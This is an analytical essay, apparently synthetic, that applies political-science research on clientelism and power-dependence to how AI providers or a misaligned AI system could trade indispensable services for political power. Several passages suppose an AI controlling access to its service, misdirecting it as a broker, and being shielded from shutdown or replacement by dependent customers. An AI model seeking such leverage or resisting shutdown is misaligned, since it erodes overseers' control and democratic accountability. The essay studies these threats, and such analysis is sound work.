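# How an AI could gain political power by providing indispensable services

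## What clientelism is and why it bears on AI

Clientelism is the practice of giving benefits to particular people on condition that they give political support. The patron controls the benefit and expects support for it, and the client receives it. Clientelism occurs in both democracies and autocracies, and the benefit can be almost anything. *Clientelism* (Hicken, 2011), a review of the field, mentions cash, cookware, corrugated metal, government jobs, housing, health care and protection.

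An AI service is also a benefit that somebody controls. If people, firms or ministries came to depend on one, whoever set the terms of supply might be able to ask for political support as well as money. Political scientists have studied parties, landlords and employers as patrons for decades, but no established body of research treats AI providers this way. Each finding about those patrons therefore needs its own argument before it can be applied to an AI provider.

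### Ten bags of food, forty voters

In July 2003, a party worker in Villa Mercedes, Argentina, described her job to a team of researchers. She worked for the Peronists, a party with deep roots in working-class neighbourhoods. She had to get the roughly forty voters in her area to the polls and get them to vote Peronist, and the party gave her ten bags of food to do it. *Perverse Accountability* (Stokes 2005) examines how a worker in her position chooses who gets the food. She said she helped the people who complained most, the ones who wanted to know what she was going to give them. Stokes takes this as a hint that the food goes to people whose support is in doubt, since committed Peronists would vote for the party anyway, and builds a formal game on the idea.

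Here the party is the patron, and a neighbour who gets a bag and is expected to vote Peronist is a client. The worker is a broker, a go-between who knows the clients, delivers the benefit and reports who complied.

The ballot is secret, though, so a neighbour could take the food and vote for someone else. This gives the party a reason to monitor recipients, meaning to find out or infer whether they gave the expected support. Argentine parties printed their own ballots, and one organiser explained that workers handed voters the ballot in the taxi to the polling station, leaving them little chance to swap it. Another organiser said you can tell that a neighbour voted against you when he can't look you in the eye. Of 2,000 people whom Stokes's team surveyed in four provinces, 37% thought party workers could find out how someone in the neighbourhood had voted, and 51% thought they couldn't. These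 figures don't show whether monitoring worked, but voters who believe that party workers can find out may behave as if it were true.

The party's power over the neighbour also depends heavily on her exit option, meaning what she can get elsewhere if the party cuts her off. Losing the bag is a nuisance if her wages cover the groceries, but if they don't, the party can use her need for it to influence her.

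### What does not count as clientelism

In clientelism, benefits go to particular people and depend on their political support. Plenty of ordinary politics has only one of these features. Hicken compares two cases from Southeast Asia. In Thailand, Thaksin Shinawatra's party courted poor rural voters with a cheap health-care scheme and a debt moratorium for farmers, but people in districts that backed the opposition could get the health card too. In Singapore in the 1980s, the government began counting votes by ward, roughly a single apartment block, and the ruling party tied housing services to the results. Blocks that supported the opposition could expect to be upgraded last. Both governments aimed benefits at chosen groups in the hope of winning votes, but only Singapore's made the benefits conditional on those votes.

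The Thai scheme is an example of a programmatic benefit, one given under public rules to everyone who qualifies, whatever their politics. *Brokers, Voters, and Clientelism* (Stokes, Dunning and colleagues, 2012) sets two tests for such a benefit: the rules must be public, and they must determine who gets what. Mexico's anti-poverty programme Progresa passes both. It paid cash to mothers in the poorest fifth of households if they kept their children in school and took them for medical check-ups, regardless of how they voted. Audits found that the recipients closely matched the official criteria. Applying the second test requires checking who received the benefit. An emergency food programme in Argentina also had formal rules, but the political scientist Rebecca Weitz-Shapiro found that politicians had altered the recipient lists for partisan reasons in 85 of the 127 municipalities she studied.

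Constituency service is the help a legislator gives individual citizens, such as with a pension claim or an unresponsive government office. It goes to particular people but requires nothing in return. Bussell's *Clients and Constituents* documents much of it among Indian legislators, in a system scholars usually describe as clientelist. The boundary between the two is not always clear, and The Loop's *Clientelism* raises the long-standing complaint that scholars use "clientelism" for practices in Africa, Asia and Latin America that they would call "constituency services" in Europe and North America.

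Clientelism also differs from bribery because patron and client expect to go on dealing with each other. A policeman who takes money to forget a speeding ticket expects never to see the driver again. Hicken applies this distinction even to vote buying, so a stranger who pays for a pre-marked ballot outside a polling station is not a patron. The continuing relationship matters because it gives the patron something to take away later. *Clientelism across the public financial management cycle* (Camacho 2025), a briefing for Transparency International, similarly distinguishes clientelism from other political strategies by the fact that patrons present the benefit as a favour, not a right, and can withdraw it when support stops.

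By these standards, an AI company that sells the same model to anyone who pays the posted price is not a patron, however heavily its customers rely on it. It would become one if access, price or quality came to depend on the customer's politics. As with the Argentine food lists, no one could tell whether that had happened just by reading the published terms of service.

Clients can give support other than votes. Trantidis (2025), in *Clientelism*, argues that parties use the practice mainly to collect campaign money, endorsements, favourable media coverage and active members, because they could not afford to buy a majority one voter at a time. Trantidis also rejects the usual picture of a strong patron and a weak client. A media owner who can make or ruin a minister's career, for example, is a client more powerful than the patron. This complicates the AI case, because a company that supplies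 a government with AI also wants contracts and friendly laws from it. Each needs something from the other, and which of them is the patron depends on which could more easily end the relationship.

### The five links from service to power

Sociologists worked out a theory of that question in the 1960s. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, proposed that one party's dependence on another rises with how much it wants what the other supplies, and falls with how easily it can get the same thing elsewhere, counting what the alternative costs. Power is the same quantity seen from the other side:

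$$P_{AB} = D_{BA}$$

A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. *Patron-Client Politics and Political Change in Southeast Asia* (Scott 1972) quotes a version by Peter Blau that is easier to calculate with, in which dependence is the difference between the value of the service and that of the second-best alternative.

An extremely useful service can give its provider almost no power if the client has a good alternative. Suppose an AI service saves a tax office €10 million a year. If a rival's service would save €9 million after the costs of switching, the office depends on its current supplier for only €1 million of those savings. If the office could only fall back on clerks it let go five years ago, it depends on the supplier for close to the full €10 million.

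So usefulness is only the start of the route from service to political power. Five things have to hold:

1. People or institutions come to need the service.
2. They cannot easily replace it.
3. The provider can make the service conditional on political support.
4. The provider can tell who complies.
5. Compliance turns into political power.

The loss of clerks is a concern in the literature on public administration. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) argues that governments which automate their work may erode their own expertise, until reversing course becomes costly and impractical even when the system performs badly. This argument concerns how organisations behave and includes no count of how many have reached that point.

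A provider that people need and cannot easily leave has monopoly power, which it usually uses to make money. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a single company is behind a key medical AI, and warns that the company could hold health systems to ransom over the service's price or future development. This power is serious, but it stays commercial until the company asks for something political, such as a minister's backing for a law.

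Monitoring depends a great deal on who the client is. A secret ballot hides a citizen's vote, and the provider of a chatbot would have to infer it from what she types. A government's compliance is often there for anyone to see, in a statute, a licence or a contract. Trantidis makes the same point about donors and endorsers, whose support is public by its nature. (Some political scientists now doubt that clientelism needs monitoring at all.)

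A party can easily turn its clients' compliance into power, because enough votes win office. An AI provider would more likely gain exemptions, contracts, access to data or a seat among the officials who write the rules. It could gain some of these without any dependent clients. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) lists lobbying and campaign donations among the ordinary ways economic power influences states. A favour counts as power gained through a service only if the person granting it fears losing the service.

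Each link needs its own evidence. For example, a survey may show that people use a chatbot every day without showing whether its owner could use that habit to demand something of them. The whole route can be no more probable than its least probable link.

### Who the provider could be

Here, "AI provider" means whoever decides the terms on which an AI service is supplied, most obviously a company. According to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech and Its Implications* (2026), firms along the AI supply chain can allocate scarce capacity, set licensing terms, change the interfaces that customers' software relies on, or decline to serve a customer or a whole country.

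Governments can cut off access to AI by restricting exports of chips, design tools or cloud services. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power that develops and runs the most advanced AI, and almost every other state gets such AI through programming interfaces and cloud services. Foreign companies and the governments that regulate them therefore decide whether those states keep their access. But would-be patrons also depend on suppliers. American chip designers and cloud firms need Asian factories, and those factories need foreign equipment, so a provider that cuts off a customer may face pressure from those further up the supply chain.

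A provider could also be a faction inside a company or government, such as a few executives or the officials of one security agency, who control access without their colleagues knowing what they ask for in return. In principle, it could also be an AI system pursuing its own aims.

To become a patron, a company, government or faction needs only a service that others depend on and the ambition to exploit it. The AI can work exactly as its developers intended, and existing theories can explain why people with leverage use it. An AI system acting for itself must also be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend, and it must gain some control over who receives the service without its operators intervening. If it demands political favours because its owner told it to, the owner is the patron and the system is a broker.

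Brokers do not simply pass on their patron's wishes. Hicken describes work by Dunning and Stokes in which party leaders want benefits to reach undecided voters, while brokers prefer loyalists, who are the cheapest people to recruit. An AI agent that knew millions of customers, delivered their services and reported on them would be in roughly the same position as the woman with the ten bags. A misaligned agent in that position could misdirect the service without owning it.

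### Dependence, force and persuasion

An AI, or its owner, could also gain political power through force or persuasion. Someone could use AI to run a coup or disable a rival's army, or a chatbot could persuade its users to support a party's programme. Power through dependence rests on the prospect of losing a service. If support would end once the provider could no longer cut anyone off, it rests on dependence rather than persuasion. The encyclopedia article *Interpersonal Power*, following the social psychologists French and Raven, draws a related distinction between power, which works only where the powerful party can observe compliance, and a true change of mind, after which people act the same way unobserved.

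In real cases, the same favours can produce both gratitude and fear of losing the next favour. Plunkitt, a boss of the Tammany political machine in New York, found rooms and clothes for families whose homes had burned down, and counted on their votes afterwards. "The poor are the most grateful people in the world," he said, as quoted by Stokes and colleagues. Blau (1964), in *Exchange and Power in Social Life*, argued that a steady, one-sided supply of things people badly need leaves them obligated to the supplier as well as dependent on it. Emerson observed that people who must keep meeting a stronger party's demands tend to adjust their own values until the demands hurt less. A user who at first only complied with an AI's demands could therefore come to agree with them, and a survey taken after that change would record only the agreement.

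Emerson's theory also makes the evidence harder to interpret. He defined power as a potential, which shows only when the stronger party demands something the weaker one would rather refuse. A provider that has never made a political demand may lack political power, or may have it and not have used it.

### What carries over from parties to AI

This literature is useful mainly for its tested mechanisms, which explain what makes a threat to withdraw a benefit credible, when clients break their side of the bargain, and how they get free. In Emerson's scheme, the weaker party can restore the balance in four ways. It can want the service less, find another source, give the stronger party more reason to need the weaker one, or join with others so that the stronger party has nowhere else to turn. All four make sense for a ministry facing an AI supplier. Joining with others is the hardest, at least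 for individuals. Hicken notes that a client alone can seldom force a patron to keep a promise, and that clientelist systems make it very difficult for clients to act together.

The analogy between AI systems and patrons is weakest in what the patron wants. The patrons in this research were people and parties that needed votes, or at least loyal followers, and that need gave their clients some protection. Scott observes that a client depends on one patron, while the patron depends only a little on each of many clients. A company with millions of subscribers can likewise lose any one of them with little effect, but it cannot lose them all. An AI system with aims of its own might not need subscribers' money or anyone's vote, in which case it would have less reason to bargain with them or treat them well. Findings about how parties behave are therefore a poor guide to how such a system would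 act.

Scarcity is another difference. The worker in Villa Mercedes had ten bags of food for forty people, so she had to choose who got one, and that let her attach a condition. Software costs little to copy, and a company that turns away a paying customer for political reasons loses revenue. The computing capacity that runs the largest models is much more like the bags of food, because there is not always enough of it and somebody has to decide who waits.

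## What formal models say about benefits and control

In clientelism, a patron gives a client benefits in exchange for political support, but both have reasons to cheat. If a party gives a voter a bag of food before the election, she can still vote as she likes. If she votes first, the party can keep the food. Unless something solves this commitment problem, a party that understands its position will hand out nothing, and clientelism will not start.

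Earlier theorists mostly avoided this problem. Stokes notes that Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins, in their 1986 model of party favours, assumed that candidates keep their promises after winning. Stokes instead worked out when it is in candidates' interest to do so.

### A game between a party and a voter

The model represents political opinion as a line. The party that hands out rewards is at $x_1$, its rival is further right at $x_2$, and the midpoint between them is $x^*$. The utility of a voter at $x_i$ falls by half the square of her distance from the party she votes for, and rises by $b$ if she gets a reward. Without rewards, she votes for the nearer party.

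For a voter to the right of the midpoint, then, voting for the party with the food has a cost. Call it $c$ (a shorthand that Stokes doesn't use):

$$c = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(x_i-x_1)^2-(x_i-x_2)^2\right] = (x_2-x_1)(x_i-x^*)$$

The cost rises as she moves away from the midpoint, and also as the two parties move apart.

If the party and the voter deal with each other only once, she takes the food, votes for the rival and saves herself $c$. The party expects this and gives her nothing. In Stokes's simple example of what they lose, each side gets 3 if the party gives the reward and the voter complies, but only 2 if neither does. A voter who takes the reward and defects gets 4, as does a party that gets the vote without giving the reward. This is a prisoners' dilemma, because each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had kept the deal.

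The outcome changes if the party and the voter expect to meet again at every election indefinitely. Stokes assumes that once the party catches a voter defecting, it never rewards her again. Argentine party workers described something close to this. One organiser, asked how she treated a man she had helped who then seemed to have voted for someone else, replied, "He's dead. He died, forever."

The game needs two more quantities. The party catches a defection with probability $p$, and the voter values a benefit at the next election at $\beta$ times its value today, where $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. A voter who defects once gains $c$ now. If the party catches her, she loses the reward at every later election but no longer has to vote against her own views, so each time she is worse off by $b - c$. She therefore complies if

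$$c \le p\,\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\,(b-c)$$

Collecting the terms in $c$ gives

$$c \le \lambda b, \qquad \lambda = \frac{p\beta}{1-\beta+p\beta}$$

and putting back the definition of $c$ gives Stokes's condition:

$$x_i \le x^* + \lambda\,\frac{b}{x_2-x_1}$$

(One sentence of commentary in the paper swaps $p$ and $1-p$. The algebra takes $p$ as the chance of being caught.)

The number $\lambda$ is the share of the benefit's value that the party can turn into obedience. If the party can never catch people who vote against it, or if voters don't care about the future, $\lambda$ is zero and the party can buy votes only from people who have no preference about which side wins.

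Suppose the parties stand at 0 and 10 and the reward is worth 20. With $\lambda$ at 0.9, the party at 0 can buy voters between 5 and 6.8. These voters lean slightly towards the rival, and Stokes calls them weakly opposed. A voter at 8 dislikes the party too much for the reward to win her over. A voter at 3 would vote for the party anyway, so she can't credibly threaten to leave, and the party has no reason to pay her. Stokes notes that loyal voters therefore have a reason to pose as undecided, though the model leaves this out.

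Patience can make up for a lot of bad monitoring. With $\beta$ at 0.9, a party that catches every defection has a $\lambda$ of 0.90, and one that catches only a tenth of them still has 0.47. With $\beta$ at 0.5, those figures fall to 0.50 and 0.09. Stokes observed a case in which people expected the relationship to have no future. In 1985, shortly before an election, a party from outside a working-class neighbourhood of Lima opened a soup kitchen there. Residents predicted that it would close after the vote, which it did, and its implicit appeal for support did not sway them.

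A bargain can last when this condition holds, but one may never form. Repeated games like this usually have several stable outcomes, including one in which the party never pays and the voter never complies.

Applied to an AI provider, the game implies that small demands are more likely to succeed, because the result depends on $c$, what the client loses by doing what the provider wants, compared with the value of the service. A ministry that would never accept an AI supplier's choice of prime minister might well accept its wording for an obscure procurement rule. The best reward is one that the client values highly and the patron can supply cheaply, which is why Stokes expects parties to concentrate on the poor. An AI service may be such a reward for rich clients too, because a copy costs its owner little and can be worth a great deal to a tax office or a bank.

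### Adding an exit option

In Stokes's game, a voter whom the party drops simply goes without. The following extension is not in the paper, but it takes only one change. Suppose that a client who loses the benefit can replace a share $s$ of it elsewhere, with no political strings attached. Getting caught now costs her $(1-s)b - c$ each time, and the same steps lead to

$$x_i \le x^* + \lambda(1-s)\,\frac{b}{x_2-x_1}$$

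The patron can turn only $\lambda(1-s)$ of the benefit into obedience. With $\beta$ at 0.9, the values are:

| Chance of being caught | No replacement | Half replaced | Four-fifths replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.18 |

Good alternatives can protect a client even from perfect monitoring, which matters for governments because their compliance is so often public. A patron who detects every defection, but whose clients can replace four-fifths of the benefit, has a factor of 0.18. The factor rises to 0.47 for a patron who detects only one defection in ten but whose clients have no alternative. Such a patron would need to detect only about one defection in forty to reach 0.18.

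For the tax office in the previous section, which could get €9 million of its €10 million annual savings from a rival, $s$ is 0.9. A supplier that sees everything the office does could get the office to accept demands costing up to €0.9 million a year. If it has no alternative, the limit is €9 million.

Switching costs need separate treatment because a client incurs them once, not every year. If leaving has a one-off cost $k$ and is still worthwhile, the condition becomes $c \le \lambda[(1-s)b+(1-\beta)k]$. With $\beta$ at 0.9, only a tenth of the switching cost enters the condition, so the cost must be large to make much difference. If moving to a rival costs as much as five years of the service is worth, the 0.18 in the table rises to 0.63, even though the rival's product is nearly as good.

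The extension assumes that the alternative comes with no political demand. If every AI supplier wanted the same law, or if one government controlled them all, a client could not escape the demand by changing supplier, and $s$ would be close to zero however many firms were in the market. Russian company towns, where surveys have been conducted, are a real setting in which people have few other employers.

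### Why a job binds and a road does not

The party in Stokes's model gives out food, but patrons have often preferred to give out government jobs, even though jobs cost far more and can fill offices with people who have little to do. In *The Political Economy of Clientelism* (2013), James Robinson and Thierry Verdier explain this apparent waste as a solution to the commitment problem.

A job is a selective benefit because a politician can give it to one person and not to her neighbour, and it is reversible because he can take it back. The worker will also lose it if he loses office, because a rival will want the post for somebody else. Her future income therefore depends on his winning, which gives her a reason to vote for him. A road has none of these properties. Once the politician has built it, he can't stop a disloyal voter from driving on it, and it will still be there if he loses. The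 same is true of a school building, but not of the teaching posts in it.

Robinson and Verdier conclude that patronage works best as a political strategy where inequality is high and productivity is low. A public job gives the politician a hold over the worker only if it pays better than the worker's exit option, which here is the wage available elsewhere. In a poor economy, the public job usually does pay better.

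An AI service that runs through an account on the provider's computers is selective and reversible. The provider can close one customer's account, slow it down or move it to a weaker model, and can undo any of this the next day. A model that the customer has downloaded and runs on its own machines is much more like the road. The developer may have chosen who got it but can't take it back, and the model will keep working even if the developer goes bankrupt. Many arrangements fall in between. A ministry might run a model on its own servers but need the supplier for security fixes and new versions. The supplier's hold is then small at first and grows as the ministry's version becomes outdated.

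The third property is less common. A commercial AI account normally continues whoever wins an election, so the customer has no special reason to care about the result. That changes if one party promises to ban the provider or cancel its contracts, because the customer could then lose the service if the provider's political allies lose. It also changes if a ruling party hands out AI access itself. For example, if the party gave small firms free computing time, and the firms expected this to stop when it left office, the benefit would have all three properties of the patronage job.

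### Patrons who weaken the alternatives

So far, patron and client have both taken the exit option as given. But a patron who gains from the client's lack of alternatives has a reason to keep the client from gaining any. Anderson, Francois and Kotwal (2015), in *Clientelism in Indian Villages*, looked for this behavior in the western Indian state of Maharashtra. Village elections there were free, well attended and honestly counted, yet landowning minorities blocked policies that would have helped the poor majority.

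The benefit in this case was insurance. Farm labourers with no savings need help when someone falls ill or a daughter marries, and landlords lent them money, found them a hospital bed or spoke to an official for them, or arranged for someone else to help. In return, the labourers voted for the landlords or their candidates for the village council. *One Kind of Democracy* (Anderson, Francois and colleagues, 2015) examines this arrangement through a state scheme that offered paid work to anyone who asked for it. The central and state governments paid for the scheme, and the councils only had to run it. Yet in a survey of about 9,000 households in 300 villages, it was operating in only 20% of the villages.

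The researchers compared villages where the dominant caste, the Marathas, held the most land with villages of similar soil and climate where another caste did. In the Maratha-dominated villages, the scheme was about 8% less common, daily wages were 8% to 10% lower, and farm profits were higher. Guaranteed public work would have given labourers an alternative, so they could have asked for better pay and relied less on the landlord in an emergency. Landlords could prevent both by controlling the council. One farmer and activist told the researchers that Maratha farmers in a belt of villages along the Godavari river had stopped the government from building roads because the work would have drawn labour away from their fields, and that the roads went ahead only when workers came from outside.

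Nobody observed villagers trading their votes, and the villages may have differed in ways the survey didn't measure. The researchers did check some other explanations. If Maratha landlords were simply better politicians, their villages should have had better public services, but they didn't. The 8% difference is also small compared with the 80% of villages that had no scheme at all. Landowners of other castes may have had the same reason to oppose it, or the main obstacle may have been something else. In the survey, for example, many villagers didn't know about the programme. The landlords may have been partly responsible for that, since villagers often learned about government schemes from the council's leaders.

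Labourers in the Maratha-dominated villages did not describe themselves as oppressed. People there trusted their neighbours more, were less likely to expect large landowners to cheat them, and gave more money and labour to village projects. Anderson and colleagues think clients valued the relationship deeply. A person can be grateful for help in an emergency and still be worse off than she would be under a public scheme that made such help unnecessary. High satisfaction among the users of an AI service would therefore be poor evidence that its provider had no power over them.

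Insurance also gives a patron more power than the cost of the favours would suggest. The landlord may pay for a hospital visit only once in several years, but the labourer needs to stay on good terms with him all the time because she can't know when she will need him. A later experiment with water cisterns in Brazil tested what happens when people become less vulnerable. A government might depend on an AI company in the same way if it used the company's best models only during cyberattacks or epidemics but had no other source of help then.

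An AI provider that followed the landlords' example would try to keep $s$ low. It might lobby against publicly funded models, oppose rules that let customers take their data elsewhere, or buy competitors. A company has ordinary commercial reasons to do all of these things, so doing them would not show that it wanted political power. These actions would still make it harder for customers to leave, and a later owner who did want political power would inherit that advantage.

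### Support that nobody has to watch

In Stokes's game, the patron can control the client only if $p$ is above zero. *A Working Machine* (Oliveros 2013) describes a kind of patronage that needs neither monitoring nor threats. The clients are Argentine municipal employees who got their jobs through politics. In return, they help at campaigns, attend rallies, monitor polling stations and do favours for voters. The politician expects much more than a vote because a job costs much more than a bag of food.

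Oliveros argues that an employee who already has the job keeps working for the mayor's re-election because she expects to lose the job, or be moved to a worse one, if he loses. Earlier accounts pointed to fear of being dismissed for not campaigning, or to a feeling of obligation. She can't easily offer her services to the mayor's opponent, who knows which side she was on. Nobody needs to check on her, since slacking would hurt her own prospects. This also explains why the jobs go to loyal supporters, whom Stokes's party has no reason to give food. Only a supporter can convincingly promise to campaign, and a known supporter has the most to fear from the other side's victory.

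Oliveros takes the third property of jobs from Robinson and Verdier and tests whether employees see it the same way, using a survey of about 1,200 local government workers in the municipalities of Salta, Santa Fe and Tigre. To measure political work that people might not admit to, the survey used list experiments, which compare how many items on a list two random groups say apply to them, so no one has to admit to any particular item. Other questions randomly varied whether a change of government was in prospect, and workers believed their jobs depended on the incumbent's success.

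In *Virginia Oliveros, Patronage at Work*, a review of the book that came out of this research, Zarazaga (2023) reports that 12% to 22% of the employees took part in activities such as campaigning, rallies and election monitoring. Supporters of the incumbent did more of this than other employees. That fits the theory, but supporters could also have campaigned out of conviction. Because the jobs went mainly to supporters, conviction is hard to separate from self-interest. One employee's campaigning also hardly affects the election result, so a purely selfish employee might leave it to her colleagues.

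Zarazaga raises a different objection, that the argument holds only where strong parties compete and everybody's loyalty is known. In Argentina, parties have weakened and offices change hands more often. In 2015, for example, the Peronists lost 11 of the 33 municipalities of Greater Buenos Aires, their stronghold. Employees in such places may learn to work for whoever is in power, and then their fate no longer depends on any one politician.

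For AI, this mechanism may matter more than Stokes's, because those who depend on the provider would lobby for it without being asked. A software firm that has built its product on one company's model has good reason to oppose a law that could put that company out of business. So does a hospital whose records system runs on the model, or an official whose career depends on having bought it. Most of this is ordinary interest-group politics rather than clientelism, like a town defending its only factory, but the provider's power still comes from dependence.

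The same reasoning applies to an AI system with aims of its own. If its operators wanted to shut it down or replace it, everyone whose work relied on it would have a reason to object, whether or not the system had asked for their help. Free-riding would be less of a problem than among Salta's municipal workers, because a few large clients, such as a defence ministry or a central bank, could make a difference on their own. But Zarazaga's objection also applies. Customers would have little reason to defend the old system if they could move to its successor as easily as an Argentine clerk can switch to a new mayor.

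### Dependence in both directions

In all these models, the patron moves first. Older sociological work on power focused more on what the client can do. Emerson applied his equation in both directions, since each side has some power over the other, and measured the stronger side's advantage as the difference. If a ministry would lose €10 million a year without its AI supplier, and the supplier would lose €8 million without the ministry, the supplier's advantage is only €2 million. Emerson pointed out that two parties who need each other equally badly can still each exert a great deal of control over the other. A government and an AI company in that position could each get large concessions, and both sets of concessions might harm outsiders.

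A third party can upset this balance without anyone intending it. Emerson's example is two children who have only each other to play with and so take turns. A new child moves in and befriends one of them, who then needs her first playmate less and gradually starts to get her own way. An AI company's first government customer is in a similar position to the other child. It may have great influence while its contract keeps the company in business, and much less after thirty other governments have signed up, even if its own contract hasn't changed. Emerson also expected such imbalances to create pressure to restore the balance, since people who depend on a single lender are ready to welcome a new one.

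Two experiments reported by Emerson give some support for the role of alternatives. People conformed more to a group the more they wanted what it offered, and less if other groups accepted them. Because the groups were small, the experiments are evidence of the direction of the effect, but not of its size for a ministry or a country.

Emerson's four ways of restoring the balance, described in the previous section, all change how much each side needs the other. In *Exchange and Power in Social Life*, Blau listed similar ways to avoid subordination. A person who needs a service can give something of equal value in return, get the service elsewhere, learn to do without it, or force the supplier to provide it. Someone who can do none of these has to comply if she wants the service to continue. Conversely, Blau argued, a supplier who wants to keep people dependent must avoid needing anything they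 have, close off other sources (as the landlords in Maharashtra did), stop them from using force, and keep them wanting what it supplies.

The main difference between a government and a farm labourer is that a government can use force. It can fine an AI company, seize its data centres or order it to keep serving a hospital. Stokes's game includes none of these options, since a voter can only comply or defect. Force is most useful to the country where the company keeps its computers and staff. A small state that buys access from abroad can pass laws but may have nobody within reach to enforce them on. Force is also limited at home if the government needs the company's engineers to keep the system running after seizing the building.

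### Assumptions that may fail for AI

In Stokes's model, a party saves a bag of food when it drops a disloyal voter, so its threat to do so is believable. An AI company that drops a customer loses a fee, so the customer may reasonably guess that the company would complain but keep selling, in which case the threat has no effect. The threat would be more believable if computing capacity were scarce, if the service were free, or if the company wanted to make an example of one customer to the others.

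The game also assumes that the voter always knows whether she has received her reward. People notice a missing bag of food, but they may not notice that an AI system has started giving them slightly worse advice. A provider could harm a disobedient client in this way, but it couldn't discipline her, because a punishment she doesn't detect gives her no reason to change her behaviour. To discipline her, the provider would have to let her know about the punishment, which would give her evidence to take to a court or a newspaper.

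Timing could make an AI provider's hold much stronger than a party's. Elections come every few years, while a client may use an AI service every day. If the provider wants something equally often, such as a daily feed of data or favourable treatment in each day's news, the next round is a day away and $\beta$ is close to 1. If $\beta$ is 0.999, a provider that catches one defection in a hundred has a $\lambda$ of 0.91, about the same as Stokes's party has with perfect monitoring. Daily contact helps the provider much less with a demand that comes up once in ten years, because the client can comply or refuse only once.

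Finally, these bargains hold because neither side can foresee when they will end, so each keeps its promises to secure the other's future cooperation. Suppose a provider, or an AI system with its own aims, asked for something that would make it permanently secure, such as a law preventing anyone from regulating it or switching it off. It would then need nothing more from the client and would have no reason to keep its side of the deal. A client who understood this would refuse, even if that meant losing the service. The models therefore lend more support to a scenario in which a provider collects many small favours over a long time than to one in which it trades its service for a single decisive concession. The danger of small favours is that they add up, while none seems worth losing the service over.

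## Surveys of how patrons watch the people they help

In Stokes's game, a party's control over a voter depends partly on $p$, the chance of catching her if she votes for someone else. Researchers can't observe $p$ directly, but they can ask people whether a party gave them anything, what they did in return, and whether they think the party could find out how they voted. Researchers must interpret the answers carefully, since few people want to admit to selling a vote.

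### How Argentine parties inferred votes

Stokes surveyed 1,920 Argentine voters in December 2001 and January 2002, about two months after an election. Of the 734 with low incomes, 89 (12%) said a party had given them something during the campaign, usually food but sometimes mattresses, clothing or building materials. The true figure may be higher, because Stokes suspects that many people were ashamed to look poor enough to sell a vote. In the whole sample, only 7% admitted to receiving goods, while 44% said that goods had gone to people in their neighbourhood and 35% could name the party responsible. The gap could also arise if parties visited only a few houses in each street.

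The parties learned a great deal from neighbours. A couple in a small city in Córdoba province told the researchers that party workers there knew everyone and how they would vote. The wife had once heard at the local Peronist office that her cousin had voted for a candidate of the rival Radical party. She asked the cousin, who confirmed it. If this kind of knowledge helps parties enforce the bargain, handouts should be more common in small places, and in the survey they were. Nine in ten interviews took place in cities of more than 10,000 people, so the survey mainly compares smaller and larger cities and provides little evidence about villages.

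Parties could also check on voters through the ballots they printed, and 15% of respondents had voted with one that a party worker gave them. Stokes estimated that a very poor Peronist woman who voted with a ballot from a party worker had a 13% chance of both receiving a reward and letting it influence her vote. If she picked up her ballot inside the voting booth, the chance was 7%. For a woman at the top of the scales for income, education and housing, it was 0.2%.

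The gap between 13% and 7% could have arisen because parties used the ballots to control votes, or just because a worker dropping off a ballot can bring food on the same trip. Stokes's measure of influence doesn't separate the two explanations well, because it puts people who received nothing at the bottom of the scale and so partly repeats the finding about who got food. She considers a similar objection, that parties delivered ballots to loyal supporters, and answers it by citing organisers who said they concentrated on people who might change their minds in the booth.

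The survey fits less well with Stokes's model, which predicts that parties will reward weakly opposed voters and ignore supporters. As the model would suggest, only 10% of recipients rated the Peronist party "very good", compared with 31% of everyone else. But nearly 60% of recipients rated it "good", and the party's sympathisers were more likely than other people to receive something. Stokes suggests that some people who answered "good" were indifferent, since the survey offered no neutral option, and that a party with many workers in a neighbourhood also wins converts there.

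Simeon Nichter, a political scientist who reanalysed the same data in 2008, had a simpler explanation. *Accidental Cumulation in Studies of Clientelism, Vote Buying, and Governance* (Golden, 2023) describes his argument that the party was giving food to its own supporters to get them to turn out. Party workers can see who comes to vote but not which ballot they cast. On this reading, the party had to check only whether its supporters came.

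### Clients who supply the evidence themselves

In *Votes for Survival*, a later study of Brazil, Nichter (2018) found that clients did much of the monitoring for their patrons. He argues that people who depend on a politician for help in hard times maintain the relationship by asking him for benefits and declaring their support in public. Because the ballot is secret, a mayor can't check whether a poor woman kept her promise to vote for him, but he can see a flag with his name on her house.

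*Declared Support and Clientelism* (Nichter and Nunnari, 2021) reports a 2012 survey of more than 3,600 people in Brazil's rural northeast. Nearly half had declared support for a candidate in that year's local elections: 38% put up flags or banners at home, 22% displayed campaign material at a rally, and 19% wore stickers or T-shirts. Almost two-thirds of respondents thought others would remember who had put up a flag. One city councillor told the researchers that a politician "has the neighborhood on a computer" and so knows who declared for him.

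Brazilians also expected mayors to favor citizens who had publicly supported them. Nichter and Nunnari gave 1,935 people online a short story about a citizen who needed something from the town's new mayor, and varied whom he had publicly backed, if anyone, during the campaign. When he had backed the winner, 39% thought he would easily get a job, compared with 18% when he had backed nobody. The gaps were smaller for a water cistern (40% and 29%) and for medical treatment (44% and 36%). There was less evidence that people expected mayors to punish opponents. Respondents thought a citizen who had backed the loser would have more trouble than an undeclared citizen in getting a cistern, but not in getting treatment or a job.

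A second experiment tested how much clients care whether the patron is watching. In it, 1,259 people took part in ten imaginary elections, using tickets for a prize draw as money. Declaring for a candidate cost 2 tickets. In the main version, one candidate had an even chance of winning and paid 5 tickets to everyone who had declared for him, and 46% declared for him. When he offered no reward, 37% did. In another version, he still offered 5 tickets but had a one-in-five chance of noticing a declaration.

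That change cut the expected reward from 2.5 tickets to 0.5, well below the cost of declaring, ignoring the small effect that a declaration had on the result. Yet 43% of participants still declared for him, and the fall was too small to distinguish reliably from chance. People seem to have responded far more to the promise of a reward than to the odds of collecting it. The stakes were tiny, though, and a family that needs water may think harder about those odds than someone trying to win a phone.

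Many of an AI provider's clients could declare support in the same way. A company that wants to keep its early access to new models can sign the provider's open letter, and an official can praise the provider at a parliamentary hearing. The provider could tell who had helped without reading anyone's private messages, and would only have to let customers believe that it remembered.

### Employers and company towns

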